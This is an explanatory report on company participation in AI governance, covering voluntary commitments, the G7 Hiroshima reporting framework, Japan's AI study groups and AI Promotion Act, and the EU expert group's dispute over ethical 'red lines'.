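# How companies take part in AI governance: government study groups, the G7 Hiroshima reporting framework and voluntary commitments

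## The ways companies take part, and why governments invite them

AI governance is the laws, guidelines, standards and institutions that societies use to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments do much of this work, but companies also play a large part. They sit on official committees, sign pledges, answer questionnaires about their safety practices and help write codes that regulators then apply. These companies include developers, which build AI models or systems, and deployers, which use AI in their own products or operations, as a bank does when it buys a chatbot for its customers. Many companies are both.

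Most of the resulting texts are soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and principles that set expectations without legal penalties. Hard law consists of statutes and regulations that courts and agencies can enforce. The G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have been especially active in soft law on AI. The G7 is a group of seven large advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose leaders and ministers meet every year, with the European Union taking part. It cannot make law, so its agreements take effect only if governments and companies choose to act on them. The OECD, based in Paris, has 38 member countries. It collects data, compares policies and issues recommendations. All its members and eight other countries have signed its Recommendation on AI. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains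 that signing is a political commitment to make their best efforts and creates no legal duty.

Officials often call the drafting of such texts a multistakeholder process, meaning that governments, companies, academics and civil society all help draft or review the rules. A process can fit that description even if one group supplies most of the drafters.

### Four forms of participation

A company can take part in AI governance in four main ways:

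- It can advise on a committee. In 2018, for instance, the European Commission appointed company staff alongside academics and campaigners to an expert group on AI. A committee that a government convenes to advise on policy, with no power to make law, is a study group.
- It can sign a voluntary commitment, a public promise to a government or international body that no law obliges it to make or keep. Seven companies, among them Google and OpenAI, promised the White House in July 2023 that they would have people attack their models to look for dangerous flaws.
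- It can report on its own practice. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they manage the risks of AI.
- It can help to draft a code that law later relies on. Developers commented on drafts of the EU Code of Practice, which a provider of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) may sign to show that it complies with the EU AI Act.

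A large developer may do all of these at once. It can influence the wording through a committee seat or a drafting role. When it signs a commitment or submits a report, it creates a record that outsiders can later cite against it.

### Why governments ask

Officials who write rules for advanced AI need to know what the models can do, how developers test them and what a given rule would cost, and a few firms hold much of that knowledge. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable because it gives regulators technical expertise and a view of what companies are doing. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those who know more, and that the dominant technology companies that supply the expertise "are not disinterested".

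Companies may also bring less evidence than this argument assumes. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources cited. For comments of the same length, businesses introduced less evidence, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

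But a citation count is a poor measure of what companies know. The results of unpublished safety tests would not appear in it, and a committee lets officials ask follow-up questions, which a written comment does not. So the finding undercuts the idea that companies are the best general source of evidence, but it is weak evidence about the things only companies know. They may not share this knowledge. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in early 2024, and several said that developers hold information back. One pointed to how little OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models.

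Governments also want speed. A statute needs drafting, hearings and votes, and the technology may have changed by the time the law takes effect, which writers on regulation call the pacing problem. A code is quicker because any organisation can write one and amend it a year later. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* gives nanotechnology as a warning. Some experts insisted that only hard law could govern it, but 15 years later the United States still had no hard law specific to it.

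Governments and others have often chosen soft law for AI because it is faster. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, researchers at Arizona State University report finding 634 soft-law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them created in 2017 or later. The public sector created 36% of the programmes, so soft law does not come only from industry. The scale of AI use is another reason to choose soft law. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* argues that no government could sensibly pay for and staff agencies to oversee every use of AI, and that the stakes of most uses are too low to need it.

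This speed has drawbacks. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), soft-law efforts on AI overlap and compete, leaving companies to work out which ones matter. Eliantonio (2023), in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Soft Law*, objects on democratic grounds that when officials in the EU use soft law in place of legislation, they can undermine parliaments and neglect the public's views. Voluntary codes are quick because no legislature has to vote on them, which is also the basis of this objection.

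The last reason is that governments can try out a practice before they require it. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), describes soft law as a "living laboratory" for ideas such as risk assessments and audits of algorithms. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that companies can test different ways of meeting the same commitment and can pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk.

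Some practitioners expect voluntary commitments to turn gradually into shared assessment methods, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports this view. It also maps the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that are home to no developer of the most capable models. As of 30 July 2026, only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. These data only partly test the view, because they come from a single date and cannot show whether that share is rising.

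### Why companies accept

The most obvious reward for companies is influence, since a firm that takes part can argue against a requirement before it is drafted. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the OECD questionnaire that drew on 110 survey responses and a set of interviews, lists the chance to shape future governance frameworks among the incentives to report. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that large companies may want regulators to turn the companies' existing practices into rules, because competitors would then have to spend money to meet them and the large companies would not.

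Companies also take part to build a reputation for responsible practice with consumers, civil society groups and potential employees. Bogen and colleagues note that if outsiders cannot tell good practice from bad, a company with stronger practices gets little credit for them and has less reason to take part.

Companies can also use a public report to answer many customers at once. A hospital that wants to buy an AI system, for example, will ask how the supplier tests it and what happens after an incident. Bogen and colleagues expect business customers in particular to benefit, since reports can clarify what a contract should cover. Salesforce, which sells software to businesses, presents reporting as a selling point in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (HAIP is the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative behind the questionnaire).

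Some companies also join a voluntary scheme hoping to avoid a statute. The OECD's *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video-game publishers, who created their own rating system to keep government out of the sector. Other companies expect a statute and want to be ready for it. Reporting helps them prepare because staff have to settle who is responsible for what, look for gaps and bring scattered policies together. Bogen and colleagues found that companies valued this internal work. The two motives look the same from outside, since both lead companies to sign the same commitments.

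### Influence and capture

Critics worry most about regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Wei and colleagues define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence produced through an identifiable channel. Their definition excludes heavy lobbying that ends in a good rule, as well as a bad rule that officials wrote with no help from industry.

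By that standard, most of the experts they interviewed did not think US policy on general-purpose AI amounted to capture in early 2024, though many disliked how much influence companies had. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which includes steering officials towards some problems and away from others, as a channel of influence. A few saw companies' own pledges as a form of agenda-setting, used to set the terms of later regulation. In the classic theory of capture, established firms lobby for strict rules that keep rivals out, but only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and most feared weak rules or none.

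Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports, then looked for them in 100 news articles published around four events: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases, most commonly involving narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation". This is good evidence that the tactics are widespread, at least in what the press covers, but weaker evidence that they worked, because an article about a company arguing against a rule does not show that officials changed the rule as a result.

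Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry take control of the information that regulators see. But public comments are open and written, whereas private meetings and committee discussions usually leave less of a record, so researchers would find it much harder to count companies' contributions there.

### Enforcement, verification and comparability

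Critics often say that nobody can enforce voluntary texts and that readers cannot compare what companies report under them. People also tend to confuse both criticisms with a separate problem, which is that nobody has checked whether the reports are true. A small invented example helps to show how the three differ.

A government might ask two companies, Alder and Birch, on a form, "Do you test your models for safety before release?" Both answer yes. Alder hires an outside team for six weeks and holds back any model that fails. At Birch, one engineer spends an afternoon typing in dangerous requests. Both answers are true, but a reader can't tell from the forms that Alder is far more careful. Reports are comparable when companies answer the same question in a form that lets a reader tell whose practice is stronger. To get comparable answers, the government has to ask for details, such as who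 ran the tests, for how long, against which risks, and what result would stop a release.

Now suppose the form does ask how long the tests took, and Birch falsely answers "six weeks". The answers are easy to compare, but to catch the false one the government needs verification, which means someone other than the company checks whether its report is true. For example, an inspector could ask for the test logs.

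The inspector finds one afternoon of logs. Enforcement is a consequence that someone other than the company imposes for breaking a promise or reporting falsely, such as a government fine or the government no longer buying from Birch. If the inspector writes a memo and Birch carries on as before, there has been verification but no enforcement.

In practice all three are often missing. About 30% of the 634 programmes in the Arizona State database publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Even that figure overstates enforcement, because it includes measures a company applies to itself, such as staff training and in-house committees. Wang and colleagues write that when there is no penalty, a company may decline to join, join and do nothing, keep only part of its promise, or carry it out in a way that nobody can check. They also warn that a public promise can make a company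 appear to be acting when it has changed nothing.

Defenders of voluntary measures reply that law is only one source of consequences. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes industry self-regulation as resting on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies, and *Soft law 2.0* suggests that insurers, grant-makers and journals could make compliance a condition of coverage, funding or publication. These consequences matter to a company that needs the insurance or the customer, but most of them depend on somebody finding out that the company did not comply. A buyer that believes Birch spent six weeks on testing will not drop it for spending only an afternoon, so weak verification tends to weaken informal enforcement as well.

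Rebecca Finlay, head of Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, made a similar complaint in July 2026. She said the field has plenty of principles but lacks "a verified, shared baseline" of good practice.

How easily companies' answers can be compared depends partly on how a form words its questions. Bogen and colleagues found that many questions in the OECD's first questionnaire amounted to "Does your organization do X?" and drew out little about what companies did. *Unmitigated?* (2026) recommends that reporting frameworks ask each company which risks it faces and which measures address each risk. It adds that the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, could already serve as a checklist, with its 72 subcategories of practices. Detailed questions take more staff time, which small firms have least of, and Bogen and colleagues warn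 that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practice.

### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

Governments have used all four forms of participation since 2018, often at the same time. Bogen and colleagues give dates for the early Hiroshima steps, Wang and colleagues for the White House signings, and the OECD (2026) for the second version of its questionnaire.

| Date | Event | How companies take part |
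| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2018 | The European Commission appoints its expert group on AI | Committee |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make commitments to the White House; eight more follow in September, and Apple in July 2024 | Commitment |
| December 2023 | G7 ministers adopt the Hiroshima policy framework, which includes a Code of Conduct for AI developers | Voluntary code |
| February 2024 | The US government launches a consortium on AI safety with company members | Committee |
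| May 2024 | Companies sign safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul | Commitment |
| February 2025 | The OECD opens the Hiroshima reporting framework | Reporting |
| May 2025 | Japan's parliament passes an AI law on which government study groups had advised | Committee |
| July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the EU Code of Practice | Drafting and signing |
| May 2026 | The OECD launches version 2.0 of the Hiroshima reporting framework | Reporting |
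| September 2026 | Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House | Commitment |

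## Japan's study groups and the law that came out of them

Japan's parliament passed a law on AI, usually called the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025. By then, company staff had sat on government AI committees for two years. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the ministries, publishes rosters, slides and summary minutes, so outsiders can see much of what companies argued.

### Who sat on the committees

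The government set up the AI Strategy Council in May 2023 to advise ministers. The Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Council: List of Members* names eight people. Four are academics, including the chair, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. One is a lawyer, and the other three run companies: Sony Research, the cloud provider Sakura Internet and the creators' agency Cork.

In July 2024 the government set up a study group under the council to consider what rules Japan needed for AI. The Cabinet Office's *AI Legislation Study Group: List of Members* lists 14 members, five of them in business seats. Fujitsu, the telecoms company NTT and the Japan Deep Learning Association each had a seat. An NEC manager represented Keidanren, a national business federation, and the president of a software firm called Real Solutions represented the Software Association of Japan.

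The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) ran their own panels, which together produced the AI Guidelines for Business. MIC's *AI Guidelines for Business Panel: List of Members* shows that METI's panel included people from Preferred Networks (a Japanese AI developer), IBM Japan, rinna, Weights & Biases Japan, Deloitte Tohmatsu Consulting, SoW Insight and THE GUILD. A smaller working group supported the panel. According to METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Working Group: List of Members*, seven of its 11 members worked at law firms, and Boston Consulting Group served as its secretariat with METI.

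| Committee | Members | Companies and industry associations | Academics | Lawyers | Consumer groups | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Strategy Council, 2023 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Study group on AI legislation, 2024 | 14 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| METI guidelines panel, first version | 18 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| METI guidelines working group | 11 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The business column may understate companies' weight, since large law firms often act for companies. The "other" member of the study group was the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body.

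MIC's panels included foreign developers, unlike the study group. MIC's *Conference toward AI Network Society: Members* (2024) lists staff from Google, Microsoft, Sony, NTT Data, the banking group Sumitomo Mitsui and a housewives' federation that campaigns for consumers. MIC's *AI Governance Panel: Members* (2025) lists Facebook Japan, Amazon Web Services, SoftBank, KDDI and Rakuten.

Several people sat on more than one of these bodies. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi, was a member of the study group, METI's panel and its working group. This overlap helps keep the texts consistent, but it also means fewer people shaped Japan's AI policy than one might expect from the number of committees.

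### The guidelines came first

The AI Guidelines for Business replaced three older sets of guidelines, two from MIC (2017 and 2019) and one from METI (2022). MIC and METI's *Outline of the AI Guidelines for Business, Version 1.0* (2024) describes how the two ministries, as joint secretariat, used the panels to gather views from industry, universities and civil society. The ministries also took account of the Hiroshima process, which Japan launched in 2023 as G7 president. They published a draft in December 2023, took public comments for a month and issued version 1.0 on 19 April 2024.

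The full panels could not have done much of the drafting. MIC's *Joint Meeting of the AI Panels: Summary* (2024) lists about 50 members or stand-ins at a 90-minute online meeting five weeks before publication. The panels more likely reacted to a text that officials, consultants and the working group had prepared.

The guidelines divide organisations into developers, providers (which build AI into services) and users (which apply it in their business). Each can look up the risks of its role and match its precautions to their size. In *Latest Developments in AI Governance Policy*, METI official Shiho Nagano (2025) says the guidelines are meant to help businesses act voluntarily, and that new versions come out once or twice a year.

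Even so, some companies worried that the voluntary guidelines would act as rules. In its *Comments on the Draft AI Guidelines for Business* (2024), the Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business federation led by Rakuten's founder Hiroshi Mikitani, asked the ministries to consider whether the guidelines amounted to excessive regulation. It also pointed out that the guidelines had no legal force but included some things existing law already required, which could leave a company unsure which parts it had to follow.

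### How the study group worked

The study group first met on 2 August 2024 at the prime minister's office, jointly with the AI Strategy Council (Cabinet Office, *Minutes of the First Study Group Meeting*, 2024). Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, gave it four principles: balance innovation against risk, keep up with fast change, fit with other countries' rules, and make sure the government buys and uses AI properly.

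Officials then brought in fifteen researchers, companies and other bodies to give evidence, ten of them at two meetings in September. Each gave a short presentation and answered members' questions. The published minutes name the witnesses and summarise their answers, but do not name the members who asked questions or commented. Readers can therefore see what Google told the group, but not what the Fujitsu or NTT member said in discussion.

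The group did not meet between 12 September and 26 December. On 26 December, Cabinet Office officials presented a finished draft report, which members discussed from 8:30 to 9:30 that morning, according to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the Fifth Study Group Meeting* (2024). At 10:00 they joined the AI Strategy Council at the prime minister's office, where nobody objected to the draft, according to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the Sixth Study Group Meeting* (2024). Members may well have seen earlier versions in private, but no public record shows what, if anything, they changed.

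The government took public comments on the draft for four weeks. According to the council and study group's *Results of the Call for Comments on the Draft Interim Report* (2025), 1,868 individuals sent 4,217 of the 4,557 comments, and 38 organisations sent the rest. The organisations included JANE and an electronics industry association, as well as a consumer association, a newspaper association and a federation for anime workers.

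Individuals mostly wrote about false information and regulation. Organisations often asked that government investigations and outside certification not go too far. Officials then added examples of relevant laws, such as labour law, and a mention of rules elsewhere that require labels on AI-generated content. They told members that the substance had not changed, according to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the Seventh Study Group Meeting* (2025). After another half-hour meeting, on 4 February 2025, the group adopted its *Interim Report* (2025).

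Officials also wrote the bill. The Cabinet Office's *Explanatory Materials for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau* (2025) explain it article by article for the government lawyers who check bills. The paper dates from January 2025, so the Cabinet Office had worked out much of the law before the study group adopted its report.

### What companies asked for, and what reached the text

NTT gave evidence on 12 September 2024. It proposed that the government start with soft law, collect cases in which AI had done harm, and write hard law only where those cases showed a need. It also preferred a list of banned practices to a list of permitted ones, because it feared the latter would become excessive regulation in practice. The Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the Fourth Study Group Meeting* (2024) show that when members pressed NTT on whether it wanted binding rules at all, it said yes, but only after real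 cases had occurred.

The act follows much the same order. Under Article 13 the government issues guidelines, and under Article 16 it analyses cases in which AI infringed people's rights and considers measures based on them. Sumitomo Mitsui also asked the government to collect cases of misuse and base legislation on them, and several members of the group made similar comments. The final text resembles NTT's argument, but the minutes cannot establish that it came from NTT.

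Preferred Networks had appeared two days earlier. Its representative argued that start-ups could not afford heavy disclosure and reporting duties. He also opposed rules that apply to models above a certain size, arguing that developers were coming to care more about data quality than scale. The act has no size threshold and no reporting duty of the kind he opposed.

Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary proposed stricter rules, under which developers of very high-risk models would have to notify the government and the computing infrastructure running those models would need a government licence. Infrastructure companies can measure how much computation a customer uses, so they could spot a developer that had failed to notify. Microsoft is itself a large infrastructure company and might have found a licence easier to get than a smaller rival would, so the proposal did not necessarily run against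 its interests. The act includes neither requirement.

The companies that asked for light rules got them, and the one that asked for a heavier rule did not. This could be because companies influenced the government or because the government already preferred light rules. The ministries had settled on voluntary guidelines before the study group first met, and the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, told the group that Japan aimed to be the world's most "AI-friendly" country. Probably both explanations are partly true.

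Companies also lost on smaller points. Sumitomo Mitsui wanted the guidelines to recognise a fourth role, the "AI planner", who decides what a system is for before anyone builds it, but Nagano's slides from July 2025 still list three.

### What the AI Promotion Act requires

Parliament enacted the law on 28 May 2025, according to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). Arisa Ema sat on the AI Strategy Council and Fumiko Kudo on the study group. Most of the act instructs the government to support research, share computing facilities, train people and write a national plan. Japanese Law Translation provides an English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025).

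Article 7, the main provision for companies, covers anyone who develops or provides products that use AI, or who uses AI in a business. They are to "endeavor" to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries. They also "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take under the act.

The duty to cooperate is the act's most firmly worded provision for companies, but it is vague. No article lists what a company has to hand over or how quickly. At the December meeting, one member of the study group had asked for any duties to be clear and no wider than necessary, but Article 7 does little to meet either request.

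If a company does not cooperate, the government can do the following:

- It can study the case and give the company guidance or advice under Article 16, which also allows "other necessary measures".
- Its AI headquarters, a body of ministers that the act creates, can ask the company for help under Article 25 if it finds this particularly necessary.

The act gives officials no power to search premises, force companies to hand over documents or impose fines. The law firm One Asia Lawyers, in *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026), finds that only Article 7 of the 28 articles effectively addresses companies, and that none sets a penalty. An official could ask Birch, one of the two invented companies from the previous section, for its test logs, but Birch would face no penalty under this act for refusing.

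Other laws still apply, so a company whose AI leaks personal data can still face action under privacy law. Matsuo told the December meeting that existing sector laws and product-safety rules should handle the risks of AI in medical devices, self-driving cars and infrastructure. The gap is conduct that no older law covers, such as releasing a general-purpose model after very little testing.

Leaving out penalties was deliberate. One member argued in December that a law with penalties would make everyone preoccupied with the exact wording of each duty, and that Japan should start with something flexible and consider the next stage once it had experience. The House of Councillors, the upper house, seems to have shared the government's priorities. Its *Supplementary Resolution on the AI Bill* asks the government to protect human dignity, support research on aligning AI with human values, and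 weigh the benefits of adopting AI as well as the risks.

### What followed, up to late 2026

The provisions on the headquarters took effect on 1 September 2025. The prime minister chairs it and all the other ministers are members, so companies have no seat and have to take part through consultations and the ministries' panels.

On 19 December 2025 the headquarters adopted the guideline that Article 13 calls for, after two consultations of one week each. The draft left each organisation to act voluntarily, in light of what its AI does and its own role in society, and set no single definition of appropriate AI and no absolute standard. JANE's *Comments on the Draft Article 13 Guideline* (2025) supported this approach, but objected that one week was too short to gather industry's views and asked for about a month.

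The consultation changed some of the text. In the Cabinet Office's *Results of the Call for Comments on the Draft AI Guideline* (2025), one respondent welcomed additions on the sources of training data, ways to identify AI output and the involvement of stakeholders, all of which it had requested at the outline stage. Requests for binding rules had less effect. The Cabinet Office's *Results of the Call for Comments on the Guideline Outline* (2025) records calls for penalties and compulsory labels on AI-generated content, but under the draft that followed, companies would still adopt labelling technology "as necessary". When respondents objected again, officials replied that they would use the comments for reference.

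A draft "principle code" on generative AI and intellectual property followed in January 2026. It is comply-or-explain, so a company either follows each principle or says publicly why it does not. JANE's *Comments on the Draft Principle Code* (2026) asked which article of the AI Promotion Act the code rested on and complained that nobody had said what would count as an adequate explanation. A code like this can put more pressure on a company than guidance does, because outsiders can see which companies have not responded, but it depends on somebody reading the explanations.

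The ministries released version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 31 March 2026. METI's panel had changed little by then. METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Panel, Ninth Meeting: List of Members* (2026) lists 16 members. Seven come from companies or industry associations, now including Fujitsu, and two come from consumer groups, the same number as before.

In July 2026 the cabinet approved a second basic plan, the national strategy that the act requires. The plan commits the government to continually reviewing its AI rules, including the act. JANE had protested again in its *Comments on the Draft Basic Plan* (2026) that the government had allowed less than a week for comments. The federation made the same procedural request at least twice in seven months, and the government did not act on it.

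The government's main aim is still to get Japan to use AI. The Cabinet Office's *The State of AI Policy* (2026) links this to the labour shortage. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population has shrunk by about a fifth in 30 years. Officials hope that AI and robots can save about 17% of working time, equivalent to some 12 million workers.

### Arguments for and against the method

Supporters can point first to the expertise companies bring. In the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the Third Study Group Meeting* (2024), a lawyer from the AI company ABEJA says it would be pointless to make developers disclose their red-teaming (trial attacks on a model to find its flaws), because they had no agreed method or dataset and nobody could compare the results. One member replied in the closing discussion that the group had to take this point seriously. Officials might not have made this useful observation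 on their own.

But the same observation could support a rule. If disclosures are useless because every company tests differently, a government could set a common test. The ABEJA lawyer himself wanted a standard that smaller firms could meet. After expert witnesses explain what is wrong with a proposal, officials still have to decide whether to drop it or fix it.

The method was also fast, with less than ten months between the study group's first meeting and the vote in parliament. And it won industry's consent, which a law with no penalties depends on. A member who spoke for business said in December 2024 that the draft properly reflected business's views, and praised its consideration for companies. JANE broadly agreed in its *Comments on the Draft Interim Report* (2025), and argued that Japanese firms needed reassurance about safety before they would adopt AI.

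Critics can point out that consumer groups had one of the 14 places on the study group and none on the AI Strategy Council. One member called for strict legal rules against fraud that targets consumers, but the act contains none. Another said the process should do more to involve civil society. Public comments partly make up for this limited representation, but they came after officials had written the draft, and they led to additional examples more than to new rules.

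The choice of witnesses also skewed the evidence. At the end of the September hearings, a member said the group had collected examples of responsible AI use and suggested it also gather information on harm from irresponsible companies. Well-run companies are more likely to accept an invitation to explain their safety work. Voluntary guidelines also work best for these companies, so a committee that hears mostly from them will tend to overrate soft law.

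Members also raised the problem of weak sanctions. One said in September that soft law alone lacked force and that ministries should monitor companies and amend the law where necessary. In December another gave the example of the OECD's AI principles, which Japan had helped to write. Under the principles, a person harmed by an AI decision should be able to get an explanation and challenge the result. The member said that surveys suggested few Japanese companies knew the principles, and that employers who used AI to screen job applicants did not appear to follow them. The government can now investigate such an employer and advise it to change. If the employer ignores the advice, the AI Promotion Act imposes no penalty, and the applicant has to rely on older laws.

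## Company seats on expert bodies in the European Union and the United States

Japan's official minutes record what the study group discussed, but not which member said what. The European Union convened a similar committee a few years earlier, and several of its members later argued in public about what happened in its meetings. Their accounts show in unusual detail how company members can change a text. The United States set up two bodies with many company members in 2024, which left much less of a public record.

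### The EU's expert group on AI, 2018 to 2020

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, issued an open call in March 2018 for members of its High-Level Expert Group on AI. It appointed 52 people in June, according to its announcement, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The group's two main jobs were to propose ethics guidelines and make policy recommendations, and it was also to help the Commission prepare legislation, according to the register entry in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

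Companies held 23 of the 52 seats on the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed members for *No red lines*, counted 26, or half, when they included lobby associations. They also counted ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and four experts in ethics. Three members had ties to the software company SAP: one of its AI experts; the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association for large technology firms; and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

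The group published a draft for consultation in December 2018 and its final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are voluntary and set out seven requirements for AI systems, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. They are more detailed than most documents of this kind. For instance, they say that people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system has a decisive effect on their lives.

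### The dispute over "red lines"

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the four ethics experts. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked on machine learning at the online retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens by the state, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide the fact that they are AI.

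None of these remained a red line. Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*, his slides for a European Parliament seminar three weeks before publication, called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and said that they no longer contained anything non-negotiable. He later described the editing in a German newspaper, in a passage quoted in the mailing-list thread *Articolo What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives* (2022). Metzinger writes that Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, asked him whether they could remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, along with other members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on deleting the phrase "red lines" throughout. By his account, the group deleted three of the red lines and watered down the others into "critical concerns".

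Metzinger called this "ethics washing", meaning that companies keep an ethical debate going to delay or prevent laws. He was less harsh about the guidelines themselves. In extracts from *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he calls them a compromise he is not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject.

Pachl supported much of Metzinger's account. She told Klöver and Fanta that industry members played down the risks of AI, and that the head of Digitaleurope had worked to remove the term "red lines". The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, also agreed with Metzinger. He had helped Metzinger write some passages that the group did not adopt, but he was not a member, so his account is weaker evidence of what happened in the meetings.

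Other members remembered it differently. Stefano Quintarelli replied in the same mailing-list thread, in Italian, that Metzinger had come to few meetings and had once arrived with a film crew and left soon afterwards. He remembered Metzinger's proposed red lines as being about superintelligence and conscious machines. He wrote that nearly everyone in the group took these ideas about as seriously as chemtrails, and that the group cut two pages on the subject and added a footnote, with only a couple of members dissenting. Quintarelli says he got the footnote's wording changed from "science fiction" to "unrealistic".

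Quintarelli also defended the process, saying that members were unpaid and divided up the work themselves, without interference from the Commission. He said they changed their own assignment from "trusted AI" to "trustworthy AI". He also confirmed that Metzinger had signed the guidelines without objecting or proposing a minority opinion, a point another participant had attributed to O'Sullivan, a fellow member.

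The two accounts mostly concern different cuts. Klöver and Fanta report that the section on long-term risks was cut after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if it stayed, so industry pressure is a poor explanation for that cut. Quintarelli does not say who asked the group to drop the words "red lines" and "non-negotiable", but Metzinger and Pachl both describe pressure from industry. Metzinger says other members joined in, though, and his co-author on the red lines worked for a company. Metzinger's signature shows that he preferred the compromise to no text, or did not want to hold it up, but it does not show that he was wrong about how the text changed.

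In *A human centric approach to AI*, Hasselbalch, a member of the group, judged the negotiation "actually a success". She thought the public contrast between "industry" and "civil society" was too simple, because interests also competed within each side. But she wanted the terms of such negotiations made public, including how officials choose members. She also argued that citizen scoring and autonomous weapons needed regulation as well as an ethics guideline.

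The European Commission does not seem to have answered Metzinger's account directly. In its summary of the group's work, the Commission calls the work central to its approach to AI and does not mention the dispute.

### What reached the AI Act

In June 2019 the group published its second main document, whose 33 policy recommendations were firmer on some of the same subjects. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that the members spoke out against mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the rating of citizens.

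Fanny Hidvegi, a member of the expert group from the digital-rights organisation Access Now, found the document too vague about safeguards, red lines and enforcement, as quoted in Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, argued that the group had neglected who holds power over data and computing infrastructure. A commentary in Wired-Gov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* objected instead that the group warned against "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation" and then asked for new regulation of the critical concerns. It argued that the Commission should first let companies try out the guidelines.

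The group turned the guidelines into a self-assessment checklist before its mandate ended in July 2020. Two of the group's ethicists wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts in its February 2020 policy paper on AI. Quintarelli, who disagreed with Metzinger about much else, also said politicians adopted only a small part of the group's recommendations.

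The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its preamble cites the 2019 guidelines and repeats the seven requirements as non-binding principles, and the act's duties for high-risk systems cover several of the same subjects, such as human oversight, data quality and robustness. The law also returned to most of the subjects on the red-lines list:

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
| --- | --- |
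| Citizen scoring | Banned where the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated setting |
| Identifying people by their faces | Police may not do this live in public places, with listed exceptions |
| AI that hides what it is | No general ban, but people must usually learn that they are dealing with an AI system |
| Autonomous weapons | Outside the act, which excludes military uses |

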